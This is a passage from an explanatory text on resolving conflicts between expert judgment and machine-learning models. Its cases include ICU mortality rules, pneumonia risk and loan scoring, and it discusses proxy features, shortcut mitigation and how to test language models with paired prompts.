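The coma score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully alert one. Staff could not assess how responsive intubated patients (those with a breathing tube) were, so their score was recorded as the lowest possible. The clinicians took a low score to mean a deep coma, but in these records it often meant that the patient was intubated. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The team that maintains the database confirmed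 this coding, which researchers using the data had largely ignored.

The original data had no field for intubation, so Gennatas and colleagues had to recover it from a later release. Intubation was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that distorted the relationship between the features and the outcome because it was related to both.

Intubation also explained the dispute over the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is normally a good sign, and the clinicians rated it as one. But 54% of patients had no measurement, and the researchers had filled these gaps with the average, 332.6. The two disputed rules covered patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, so they excluded everyone with a filled-in value. Only about 6% of the patients without a measurement were intubated, compared with 60% of the patients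 who had been measured. The rules therefore selected many intubated patients.

Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of those who were not. The 4.6% rate fits the clinicians' expectation, but about 60% of the patients in this range were intubated, which raised the overall death rate to around 10%. The clinicians had judged what a high ratio means for a patient's body, while the rule also reflected which patients were on a ventilator.

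To check whether a model could have inferred intubation without being given it, the researchers trained another model to predict intubation from the other features, and it was right 97% of the time. An analyst can test any suspected proxy the same way, for example by measuring how well a bank's features predict race. High accuracy shows only that the information is available to the model, which may not use it.

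Comparing feature rankings would have missed this problem. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings. The first forest used it largely as a sign of intubation, while the clinicians relied on physiology. Experts and a model can therefore agree on the top feature for different reasons, so the analyst should also run these tests on a few points of agreement.

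The clinicians seem to have been wrong about six of the 12 rules. Earlier research had linked high urea and bilirubin to death, which supports the data over the clinicians' ratings. The evidence about age is less clear. The records suggest that being over 80 doesn't make death in intensive care more likely if the patient is otherwise in fair condition. But doctors may admit only the fitter people over 80 to intensive care, in which case the clinicians could still be right about old people in general.

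### What dropping disputed rules did to performance

If the clinicians had spotted patterns found only in the original records, a model without those patterns should do better on other data. Gennatas and colleagues tested this by removing the most disputed rules, refitting the model and evaluating it on a later release of the data. That release contained the original patients, with many values regenerated, and new patients the hospital treated between 2008 and 2012. The hospital had also changed its record-keeping software in 2008.

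On held-out patients from the original data, removing rules made predictions worse. This was expected, since RuleFit had chosen the rules because they worked on that data. On both the regenerated records and the new patients, removing the most disputed rules improved predictions, but performance fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained.

When tested on the later release, models restricted to the less disputed rules also needed less data, reaching their best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models that used all the rules. With 6,400 patients, the restricted models still did significantly better (p = 0.001 for AUC). But the p-value comes from repeated samples of one hospital's patients, so it can't show that the gain would occur elsewhere. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on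 the later release.

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same method in two children's intensive-care units, predicting whether staff would successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five clinicians rated 46 rules. In the unit that supplied the training data, removing the three most disputed rules changed the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814, which could easily be chance. In the other unit, it raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799, a statistically significant improvement that Digitale and colleagues considered unlikely to matter to patients. They also tried seven versions of the filtered model without a separate dataset for choosing among them. All seven did better than the original in the second unit, three of them significantly.

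*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024) concludes from the Boston study that people are often bad at writing precise rules but can spot rules that won't generalize. The results support this only in part, because filtering also removed rules the clinicians were wrong about, such as those on urea. A better test would compare filtering by clinicians with removing the same number of rules at random. Filtering can show that expert disagreement is useful on average, but each disputed rule still has to be examined separately to find the cause of the disagreement.

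### Patterns created by earlier decisions

New data can expose a coding error or a chance pattern, but it may not reveal the effects of human decisions. In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one system learned from the records the rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

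The rule contradicted what doctors believed about asthma. But when Rich Caruana's team asked them about it, they thought the pattern was probably real, according to a talk abstract (American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. In his slides, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner.

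Using this pattern to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because classifying asthmatics as low-risk could have led the hospital to send them home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The explanation was correct, and the pattern would probably recur in any hospital that treated asthmatics as urgently. The recorded deaths also supported the pattern, so someone could find the problem only by asking how earlier decisions had affected the outcome.

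The doctors' expectation and the rule were about different situations. The records showed how many patients died after receiving the care their doctors chose, while the admission decision depended on how many would die without hospital care. Looking only at asthmatics treated at home would not fully show how many would die without hospital care, because doctors would have kept the mildest cases at home. Withholding care at random to find out would usually be unethical.

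The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, but didn't know what other dangerous patterns it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later found reason for this worry when they trained a more readable model on data about 14,199 of the project's patients. It again linked asthma to a lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but this needed further investigation.

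A feature that records what staff did instead of the patient's condition is a warning sign. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* describes models trained only on administrative data that clinicians' actions had generated, from 42.9 million hospital admissions. With charges from the first day included, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results from full medical records. A charge for an urgent scan may mainly show that a doctor was already worried. If experts object to such a feature, the model's predictions may simply reflect a colleague's judgment.

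Missing information can have the same effect. In *Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality*, an ethnicity recorded as "unknown" multiplied the odds of dying by 4.59, and one recorded as "unable to obtain" by 2.25. Perhaps staff could not ask patients who arrived unconscious or died soon after arriving. An expert who said ethnicity should not matter this much could be right, even though the pattern in the records is real.

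In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 meant that staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If an analyst tested the model with a heart rate of 80, that value would be normal for a person but absent from the training data. The result would reveal little about how the model treats healthy heart rates, because the records represented those as 0. The analyst therefore needs to know how the data were coded before running even the simplest direct test.

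### When the expert and the model answer different questions

The most disputed rule in the children's study shows how the question itself can cause a conflict. The rule covered children who had been intubated for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. The clinicians thought these children had a better than average chance of coming off the ventilator successfully in the next 12 hours. Their ratings ranked the rule 43 on a scale from 1 (worst chance) to 46 (best). Based on the training data, it ranked 1, because none of the children it covered there had come off successfully in that time.

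Digitale and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have misread the rule, which described children who were still intubated after 12 hours, whether or not anyone considered them ready to breathe alone. The clinicians may have thought only of children whom doctors considered ready at that point. Those children probably have healthy lungs, so removing the tube would be likely to succeed.

The study's design probably contributed too. The researchers excluded children who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, and they recorded each outcome 12 hours after the measurements. So for children at the 12-hour mark, they checked the outcome at about 24 hours, when almost every child in the data was bound to still be intubated. The clinicians could have been right about children in general even if their expectations didn't match these records. The success rate was also higher in both test sets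 than in the training data, so the zero depended partly on which children were in the training set.

The definition of success caused a more general mismatch. Digitale and colleagues counted a case as unsuccessful if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so, as they acknowledge, their model mainly predicted when clinicians would choose to remove it rather than whether an attempt would have worked. The clinicians had to estimate the chance of "successful extubation", which they could easily have taken to mean the chance that an attempt would work.

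To check for this problem, the analyst can give the expert two or three specific cases and ask what would count as a success in each. These should include a case where nobody acted, such as a loan the bank never offered. If the expert and the dataset classify the cases differently, the expert should answer again using the corrected definition before anyone collects more data.

### When outcomes support the model

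Experts can also miss things that a model detects, as happened with knee X-rays. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on a five-level scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In a study of 4,172 American patients, Black patients reported knee pain 10.6 points higher than other patients did on a 100-point scale. The X-ray grades accounted for only 9% of this gap, which seemed to support the view that most of it came from factors outside the knee, such as stress.

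The researchers trained a neural network to predict the patients' reported pain from the X-rays. On patients kept out of training, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap. When the researchers used the predictions and the standard grades together to explain pain, the grades added nothing significant. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard grades missed.

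The network's predictions tracked pain even among patients of the same race, and did so better than the grades, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognize race and use it as a proxy for pain. The researchers also found no evidence that it relied on image artifacts or on signs specific to one recruitment site. A network trained without any Black patients explained less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

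These results support the model over the standard grades, but with limits. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. The researchers could not identify the signs it used, so a radiologist could not learn to look for them. All the patients came from one research program, and the findings still needed testing in independent populations. The network and the grades may also have disagreed partly because the grades measure visible joint damage, while the network predicted pain.

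The choice of outcome made the discovery possible. If the researchers had trained the network only to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would probably have learned their omissions as well, and its close agreement with them would have looked like success. It is easier to correct experts' mistakes with a model whose training data records something other than their opinions.

### The three loan conflicts

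The officer ranked debt as the most important feature. The explanation made debt seem unimportant only because the swaps had barely changed it, so the explanation was at fault, and neither the model nor the officer needs correcting on whether debt matters.

The officer also ranked debt above income, and it is still unclear whether debt has more effect on the model's decisions. Further queries show that cutting debt by one unit helps an applicant exactly as much as raising income by one. But the officers judged an input's strength by the effect of changing it from a typical low value to a typical high one. Among the five applicants, income varies by 17 and debt by only 10, so income has more effect by that definition. Five applicants are too few to establish what is typical, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with all the bank's recent applications.

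The postcode rule passes the direct test, so the explanation is right and the model uses a feature that the officer had forbidden. The officer had also expected A to be approved once the late payment was cleared, and the postcode penalty explains why A is still rejected. Without that penalty, the model would approve A even with the late payment.

The officer's other belief, that postcode is unrelated to repayment, needs separate evidence. The analyst should find out why the bank flagged those districts, whether the flag is a proxy for race, and whether past officers treated applicants from the districts differently. Comparing default rates among the bank's current borrowers could mislead. An applicant from a flagged district needs an income 10 higher than an otherwise identical applicant from elsewhere, so approved borrowers from those districts tend to have stronger finances. They might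 default less often even if living there did predict default.

The comparison should therefore match borrowers on income, debt and late payments. But the model refuses flagged applicants with finances like A's or C's, so the bank can't see whether they would repay. The bank could look at loans from before it used the model or at another lender's records. It could also approve a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse, if it can do so responsibly.

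Years in job is the reverse case. The explanation correctly shows that the model ignores this feature, which the officer expects to help, but the model's answers can't show whether ignoring it is a mistake. The officer may be wrong about repayment, or the old records may have hidden a real effect, for example by storing missing job histories as 0 years.

Both could also be right. People who stay longer in a job may repay more often because they earn more. Time in the job would then predict repayment on its own but add nothing once the model includes income. The analyst should ask whether the officer meant that time in the job predicts repayment on its own or that it improves a prediction that already uses income, and then compare repayment among borrowers with similar income, debt and late payments but different lengths of time in the job.

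A small bank may not have enough loans for this. Suppose 10% of borrowers who are new to their jobs default, compared with 8% of otherwise similar borrowers who have held theirs for years. The bank would need about 3,200 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 5% of the longer-employed borrowers defaulted, about 430 in each group would be enough. Until the bank has enough data, the analyst should record the conflict as unresolved.

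## Deciding what to change after a conflict

Retraining the model is a natural response to an expert's objection, but it suits only some of the possible causes.

| Cause of the conflict | What to change | How to check the change |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the model | The explanation method | Run the model on altered cases |
| The records are miscoded or incomplete | The data, followed by retraining | See whether the disputed pattern survives in the corrected records |
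| The model relies on a shortcut or a forbidden feature | The model's inputs, training or rules | Test its behavior on new cases |
| The outcomes reflect earlier human decisions | The outcome the model predicts or, failing that, the decisions it may inform | Confirm that people decide the affected cases |
| The expert and the model answered different questions | The question | Record the expert's answer again |
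| Outcome data support the model | The expert's belief | See whether the expert now predicts new cases better |

One option is to restrict a model's use until the fault can be fixed. If a hospital's model predicts a low risk of death for asthmatics with pneumonia, the hospital can leave the decision to admit them to doctors until it has better data. But the hospital has to know which patients the fault affects, and Caruana's team couldn't be sure of that with their neural network.

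### Removing a feature

Deleting a feature and retraining prevents the model from using that feature, but the model may still get the same information from other features that act as proxies. If a bank deletes postcode but keeps the branch where each customer applied, the retrained model can learn from the branch much of what it had learned from postcode. The more the deleted feature helped to predict outcomes in the old records, the more a proxy for it can improve the retrained model's predictions.

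An analyst who doesn't know which features are proxies might hope to weaken them with regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested four versions on artificial data. Four variables caused the outcome, but the researchers treated only two of them as known causes. A fifth variable, the shortcut, had no effect on the outcome and was correlated with the other variables only in the training data.

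When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, all four methods made a linear model rely on it less. When it also overlapped with the unknown causes, or was a noisy copy of the outcome, three of the four failed. The lasso, which favors models with few features, gave the overlapping shortcut all the weight because that one variable could replace two. The fourth method succeeded, but it uses estimates of how strongly each variable affects the outcome. The researchers had set these to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had effectively identified the shortcut in advance. In a neural network, regularization failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes.

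Hong and colleagues penalized variables instead of deleting them. Both methods require someone who knows the domain to decide which variables are proxies and which are legitimate predictors, because training cannot distinguish the two when they carry the same information.

### Constraining the direction of an effect

If experts agree that a higher income should never count against an applicant, the bank can enforce this during training. In a linear model, the bank restricts the weight of income to zero or more. In a model made of decision trees, the training algorithm rejects any split that would give the higher-income branch a lower score. The analyst can check the result by raising income step by step for many applicants and looking for approvals that turn into refusals.

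Such a constraint can never improve the fit to the training records, because it only rules out models that training could otherwise have produced. But it can improve predictions on new data if the experts are right and the records are sparse or misleading.

Such a constraint may also do less than the experts want. When the data favor a weight with the forbidden sign, training a linear model will usually set that weight to zero, the nearest permitted value. If a hospital required that asthma never lower the predicted risk of death, its model would probably treat asthmatics as average patients, although doctors consider them high-risk. Similarly, the loan model ignores years in job, so it already satisfies the constraint that more years must not hurt.

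### Penalizing reliance on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask experts to mark inputs that should not matter, then penalize the model for being sensitive to them. Training minimizes

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the cases, k the possible answers and j the features. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for answer k. Aₙⱼ is 1 if an expert has marked feature j as irrelevant for case n. The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second penalizes the model if a small change in a marked input xₙⱼ would change its probabilities, and the third keeps the model's parameters θ small. The method needs a model with computable slopes, such as a neural network, and only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

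Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deletion because experts' marks may be imprecise and a feature can be irrelevant in one case but relevant in another. They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

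In a second test, they attached measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the flower measurements were included.

Choosing the strength λ₁ is difficult because analysts usually tune such settings on held-out data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much higher, the model does no better than guessing.

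Another weakness of the formula is that, for a yes-or-no model, the second term is zero wherever both answers have a probability of one half, however much the marked feature affects those probabilities. A flexible model could therefore ignore postcode in clear cases but still use it in borderline ones, where it is most likely to change the outcome. The analyst should test borderline applicants separately.

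When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the inputs it relied on most, and train another that has to use different ones. After a few rounds, an expert can choose among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with gray squares, one round restored normal accuracy.

### Training on edited examples

People can also edit whole cases. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. The workers left words such as "horror" and "romantic" alone, because they tend to accompany one opinion or the other but don't express it. In the original and rewritten reviews together, such words appear equally often in positive and negative reviews,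 so they no longer help a model tell the two apart.

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from models trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with that from models trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews and their edited versions. BERT, unlike the LSTM, had already learned from a large body of other text.

| Model and training data | Ordinary film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
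|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, ordinary and edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, ordinary only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, ordinary and edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

With the edited reviews, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on familiar text and 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on text from other sources. The LSTM gained more, perhaps because it had learned less from other data.

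Later tests on a different task were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On text from new sources, training on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, worked no better than training on 8,300 ordinary ones. The model trained on edited examples did worse when they added the phrase "and false is not true", which contains a negation but leaves the meaning unchanged. Edited examples resemble their originals, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct short phrases as the ordinary one.

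Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edited examples for this task helped on new data only when there were fewer than 2,000 of them. With more data, ordinary examples worked better. Training on one type of edit did little for other types, but more varied edits helped even with the same number of examples. An expert with time for a few hundred edits should therefore vary them instead of correcting the same fault each time.

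For a must-not-matter feature in tabular data, the bank can make the edits automatically. It copies every training record, switches the postcode flag in the copy and leaves the outcome unchanged. The flag then predicts nothing, but any proxies for it remain, as they would if the bank had deleted the flag.

### Editing a model's rules

If a model consists of rules, experts can correct them directly. The analyst lists the rules, and the expert deletes one or changes its threshold. The analyst then refits the weights of the remaining rules and tests the new model on fresh cases. In the intensive-care studies, dropping the rules that clinicians most disputed slightly improved predictions on later or outside data but worsened them somewhat on familiar data.

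Refitting can undo the correction when rules overlap. If the expert deletes a rule against low-income applicants from flagged districts, refitting may give more weight to a rule against heavily indebted applicants from those districts. The expert therefore needs to see the refitted rules as well as the original ones.

Editing rules extracted from a black box changes only the description of the model, not its decisions. To change decisions, the bank could replace the black box with the edited rules, which may make its predictions less accurate, or keep the black box and send an application to an officer whenever the two give different results.

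### Changing the model or only its explanation

If training penalizes an explanation, the explanation may improve more than the model does. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), using small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a type of background or a color tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but was random in the main test.

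Two of the repair methods acted on the explanation. One penalized attribution outside the clothing, much as Ross and colleagues do, and the other rewarded attribution that matched the clothing's outline. A third instead trained the model on additional images that showed only the clothing.

For a standard image network, the two explanation-based methods increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned each method's strength for accuracy on the same test.

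Accuracy could rise for other reasons, so the researchers also tested the network on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. After training on the clothing alone, the network relied more on the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. The method worked less well for the tint, because the clothing is still tinted after it is cut out. The explanation-based methods were less consistent in changing what the network relied on.

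When the square matched the clothing in 95% of training images, one combination of methods improved accuracy, reliance and attributions but made the attributions less faithful to the network. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the attributions shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behavior did. An expert who looked only at the attributions would have overestimated how complete the repair was.

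The improvement also depended on how the researchers computed the attributions. Training had used gradients, and other gradient-based methods showed the clearest gains, while LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image showed less improvement. An analyst should therefore not judge a repair by the explanation method used in training. Better tests are changing the forbidden input to see whether the repaired model's output changes, and measuring accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works.

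### Treating a surprising rule as a hypothesis

Repairing a model to match experts is a mistake if the model relies on a real pattern that the experts missed. The analyst can instead treat a surprising rule from the model as a hypothesis about the world, state which outcome it predicts and for whom, and test it on data that was not used to produce it. On average, one in 20 false rules will pass a test at the usual 5% significance level, so a rule picked from a long list needs a stricter threshold or a second test.

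Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied judges' decisions about which defendants to jail. An algorithm that saw only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. This showed that something in the faces was related to the decisions, but not what it was. The researchers therefore had people interact with the algorithm and suggest which facial features influenced judges, producing hypotheses that others could understand and test. The researchers argue that the same procedure would work for other complex data, such as satellite images or company filings, and that generating hypotheses is valuable in itself.

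The algorithm predicted judges' decisions, not what defendants would do after release. A rule extracted from it could reveal a habit that judges don't know they have, but couldn't justify it. Likewise, if a loan model trained on officers' past decisions relies on postcode, teaching officers that rule as if it predicted repayment would only reinforce their habit.

Once fresh data support a rule, experts still have to learn it. They could not learn the signs of pain that a network found in knee X-rays, because nobody could name them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made an ambitious attempt to teach experts what a model had learned in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human examples and plays better than any person.

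For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it considered and rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger throughout the preferred sequence, and treated each as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program improve in similar positions, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

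Schut and colleagues then turned the concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to attack the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back, gave up the immediate pressure and slowly regrouped on the other side of the board. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and were then tested again. The researchers report that all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test.

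The researchers call this a preliminary, small-scale study. It compared the players only with their own earlier results, so practice or learning to expect unusual moves could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also needed access to the network's internal activity, which an outside analyst wouldn't have.

AlphaZero's moves were a reasonable standard for correct answers because AlphaZero has a record of winning. A loan model has no such record, so officers should learn its rules only after the bank has confirmed them with repayment data. The bank could then teach a confirmed rule to half of its officers, chosen at random, and compare how well the two halves predict repayment for new applicants. It should not measure success by agreement with the model, since officers can learn to imitate the model's mistakes.

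### Combining both judgments

An organization can also leave the disagreement unresolved and use both the model and human judgment. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues used records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Their algorithm had an AUC of 0.84. Medical experts who saw the same information had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, although they might have done better with the patients in front of them. The experts relied mainly on a history of diabetes and average blood sugar, while the algorithm relied mainly on how much blood sugar varied.

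When the experts saw the algorithm's prediction, their estimates improved but remained less accurate than the algorithm's. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict the risk the experts would assign to each patient, and gave its predictions to the algorithm as an extra feature. The algorithm's AUC rose by 2.46%, to about 0.86, even though the experts had been much less accurate.

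A later version of the study by Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues finds that expert judgment adds most when it differs from the algorithm's prediction but still has some relation to the outcome. Training a model to agree with experts could therefore remove the differences that make their judgment useful.

The predicted judgment contains no new facts about a patient, because the second model computes it from the same records. It probably helps by highlighting patterns that 1,537 cases are too few to reveal. If so, the benefit would shrink with more data. The researchers also estimate that better predictions could reduce readmissions by 26.4%, but they based this figure on what physicians said they would do differently, not on treating patients.

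### When a clinician may defer

When a doctor and a system disagree about a patient, someone has to decide what to do before anyone can retrain the model or collect more data. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three common responses: the doctor defers to the system, overrules it or asks a second doctor.

In one hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Research on clots this small is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding.

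The case for deferring to a system is based on its accuracy. Some philosophers argue that a doctor who knows a system is more reliable should accept its verdict, and others argue that deferring is reasonable because the system has learned from many experts. Suppose a system reads 90% of scans correctly and a doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26% of the scans, and the system will be right in 69% of those disagreements. Always deferring would therefore be more accurate than always overruling the system, but the doctor would give up a correct answer in the other 31%.

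This calculation doesn't settle the blood-clot case, because the choice of treatment also depends on how the patient weighs the risk of bleeding against the risk from the clot. The doctor knows about the patient's worries, which may not be among the system's inputs. The doctor also has to explain the decision to the patient, which is difficult if the only reason is that the system recommended it. Pozzi and colleagues warn that deferring to the system can also lead to unjustified reliance on it.

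Ethical and legal guidelines support a doctor's power to overrule the system, particularly when the doctor can't verify its output. But a doctor who overrules the system at every disagreement gains nothing from having it. A second doctor may notice a mistake specific to the first, but is less likely to correct an error that doctors share. In the transplant study, for example, the experts overestimated risk on average, so a second opinion might have repeated the error.

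Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should first establish what kind of disagreement they face, since both sides may be wrong or partly right. A doctor has good reason to defer to the system on a factual question if it has been more accurate on similar patients and the doctor has no relevant information that it lacks. The doctor has much weaker reason to defer if the disagreement is about the patient's values. Changing the inputs can help tell these cases apart. If the system recommends the same dose with and without the history of bleeding, it may not have used that history, and the doctor has a specific reason to overrule it.

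### Repairing the loan model

Because postcode must not matter, the bank deletes the flag and retrains the loan model. Suppose the new model is a linear fit to the old records, in which people who have been in their jobs longer are more likely to live in the flagged districts, perhaps because a large old factory is there. The share of applicants from those districts is zero among people new to their jobs and rises by 5 percentage points with each year. The other features carry no information about district. Retraining then moves the lost penalty of 10 points onto years in job, at 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points a year:

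score = income − debt − 5 × late payments − 0.5 × years in job

The test that exposed the original violation no longer works, because the model doesn't receive the flag and switching it can't change a decision. The analyst instead looks for proxies by predicting the flag from the remaining features, and finds that years in job helps predict it. Altered applications confirm that the model uses years in job, because the model now rejects A with six years and approves A with none. The officer's record indicates the same fault, because the officer expected longer employment to favor approval.

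The bank can delete years in job too, or constrain its weight so that more years never lower the score, which brings the weight to zero. The model can then no longer apply the old penalty through a feature, so it deducts points from every applicant's score instead. If applicants average four years in their jobs and 20% of them come from flagged districts, the deduction is 2 points. The table gives the scores, which the analyst can't see.

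| Applicant | Original model | Without the flag | Without the flag or years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, refused | 17, refused | 18, refused |
| B | 15, refused | 10, refused | 13, refused |
| C | 16, refused | 24, approved | 24, approved |
| D | 14, refused | 13.5, refused | 12, refused |
| R | 35, approved | 34, approved | 33, approved |

The final model still refuses A, but it would refuse anyone with the same income, debt and late payments. Clearing A's late payment raises the score to 23 and gets A approved, as the officer had expected.

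The bank could get the same scores by keeping the flag during training and then entering its average value, 0.2, for every applicant when the model makes decisions. Including the flag in training should keep the penalty from shifting onto years in job. The bank would need legal advice on whether it may use the flag even in training.

The analyst then repeats the comparison on applicants who were not in the training records or the earlier tests. Approval rates should be about the same in flagged and other districts for applicants with similar incomes, debts and late payments. A remaining gap could point to another proxy, possibly a combination of features. The bank should also check how well the new model predicts repayment. If the flag was a shortcut, predictions for current applicants should improve without it. If the flag did predict default, predictions may get worse, and the bank has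 to accept the lower accuracy.

Four of the officer's five expectations about direction now match the model, up from three. The conflict over years in job remains unresolved. The bank should run the proxy tests again whenever it retrains the model.

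## Applying the comparison to language models

Suppose the bank drops its application form and lets people describe their finances in a letter. A language model, a system that reads and writes text, then recommends approval or refusal. The analyst can still change the letter and see whether the recommendation changes, but the letter has no postcode field to switch from 1 to 0. The model could infer the district from an address, the name of a school or a mention of the old factory.

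### What free text changes

In text such as a letter, the features have to be concepts, such as "lives in a flagged district" or "has missed a payment". The analyst and the officers also have to agree on what counts as an example of each concept. They might disagree, for instance, about whether an applicant who wrote "I was a few days late once, over Christmas" had missed a payment.

Editing a concept also tends to change other things. If the analyst has a second model rewrite a letter in a more anxious tone, the new version may be longer, leave out a figure or correct the spelling. Even changing "he" to "she" in a description of stomach pain adds several possible diagnoses.

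A language model's answers also vary between runs, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. If a model approves a letter on 80% of runs, two runs on the identical letter will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An analyst who ran the original and edited letters once each would mistake this random disagreement for an effect of the edit. An edit that lowered the approval rate from 80% to 70% would raise the disagreement only to 38%.

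A language model can also generate reasons for its answer. These reasons are more output from the same black box, so the analyst has to test them like any other explanation.

### Testing with paired prompts

The analyst usually tests the model with pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. Before running them, the analyst records what effect the officers expect from each edit. The expected effect is zero for any concept on the must-not-matter list. If a concept should matter, the officers give a direction and the smallest effect they would accept.

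Each test edit needs a control edit, which is similar in kind and size but shouldn't affect the answer. If the test edit moves an applicant to a flagged district, the control moves the applicant to a different unflagged one. If the test edit adds a sentence about a missed payment, the control adds a harmless sentence. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the edits should compare a sample of the pairs and list every difference they find.

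Suppose the analyst takes 200 letters from applicants in ordinary districts and runs each version ten times, with these invented results:

| Version of the letter | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Address in another ordinary district | 60% |
| Address in a flagged district | 52% |
| Harmless sentence added | 62% |
| Sentence about a missed payment added | 38% |

The effect size is the test version's approval rate minus the control's. It is −8 percentage points for the flagged district and −24 for the missed payment, so living in the flagged district lowers the approval rate a third as much as missing a payment.

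To find the margin of error, the analyst calculates the difference for each letter. If these differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 25 / √200, or about 3.5 points either way. The formula uses the number of letters instead of the 2,000 runs because repeated runs of one letter reveal little about how the model treats others. The analyst should also report how many letters had positive differences and how many had negative ones.

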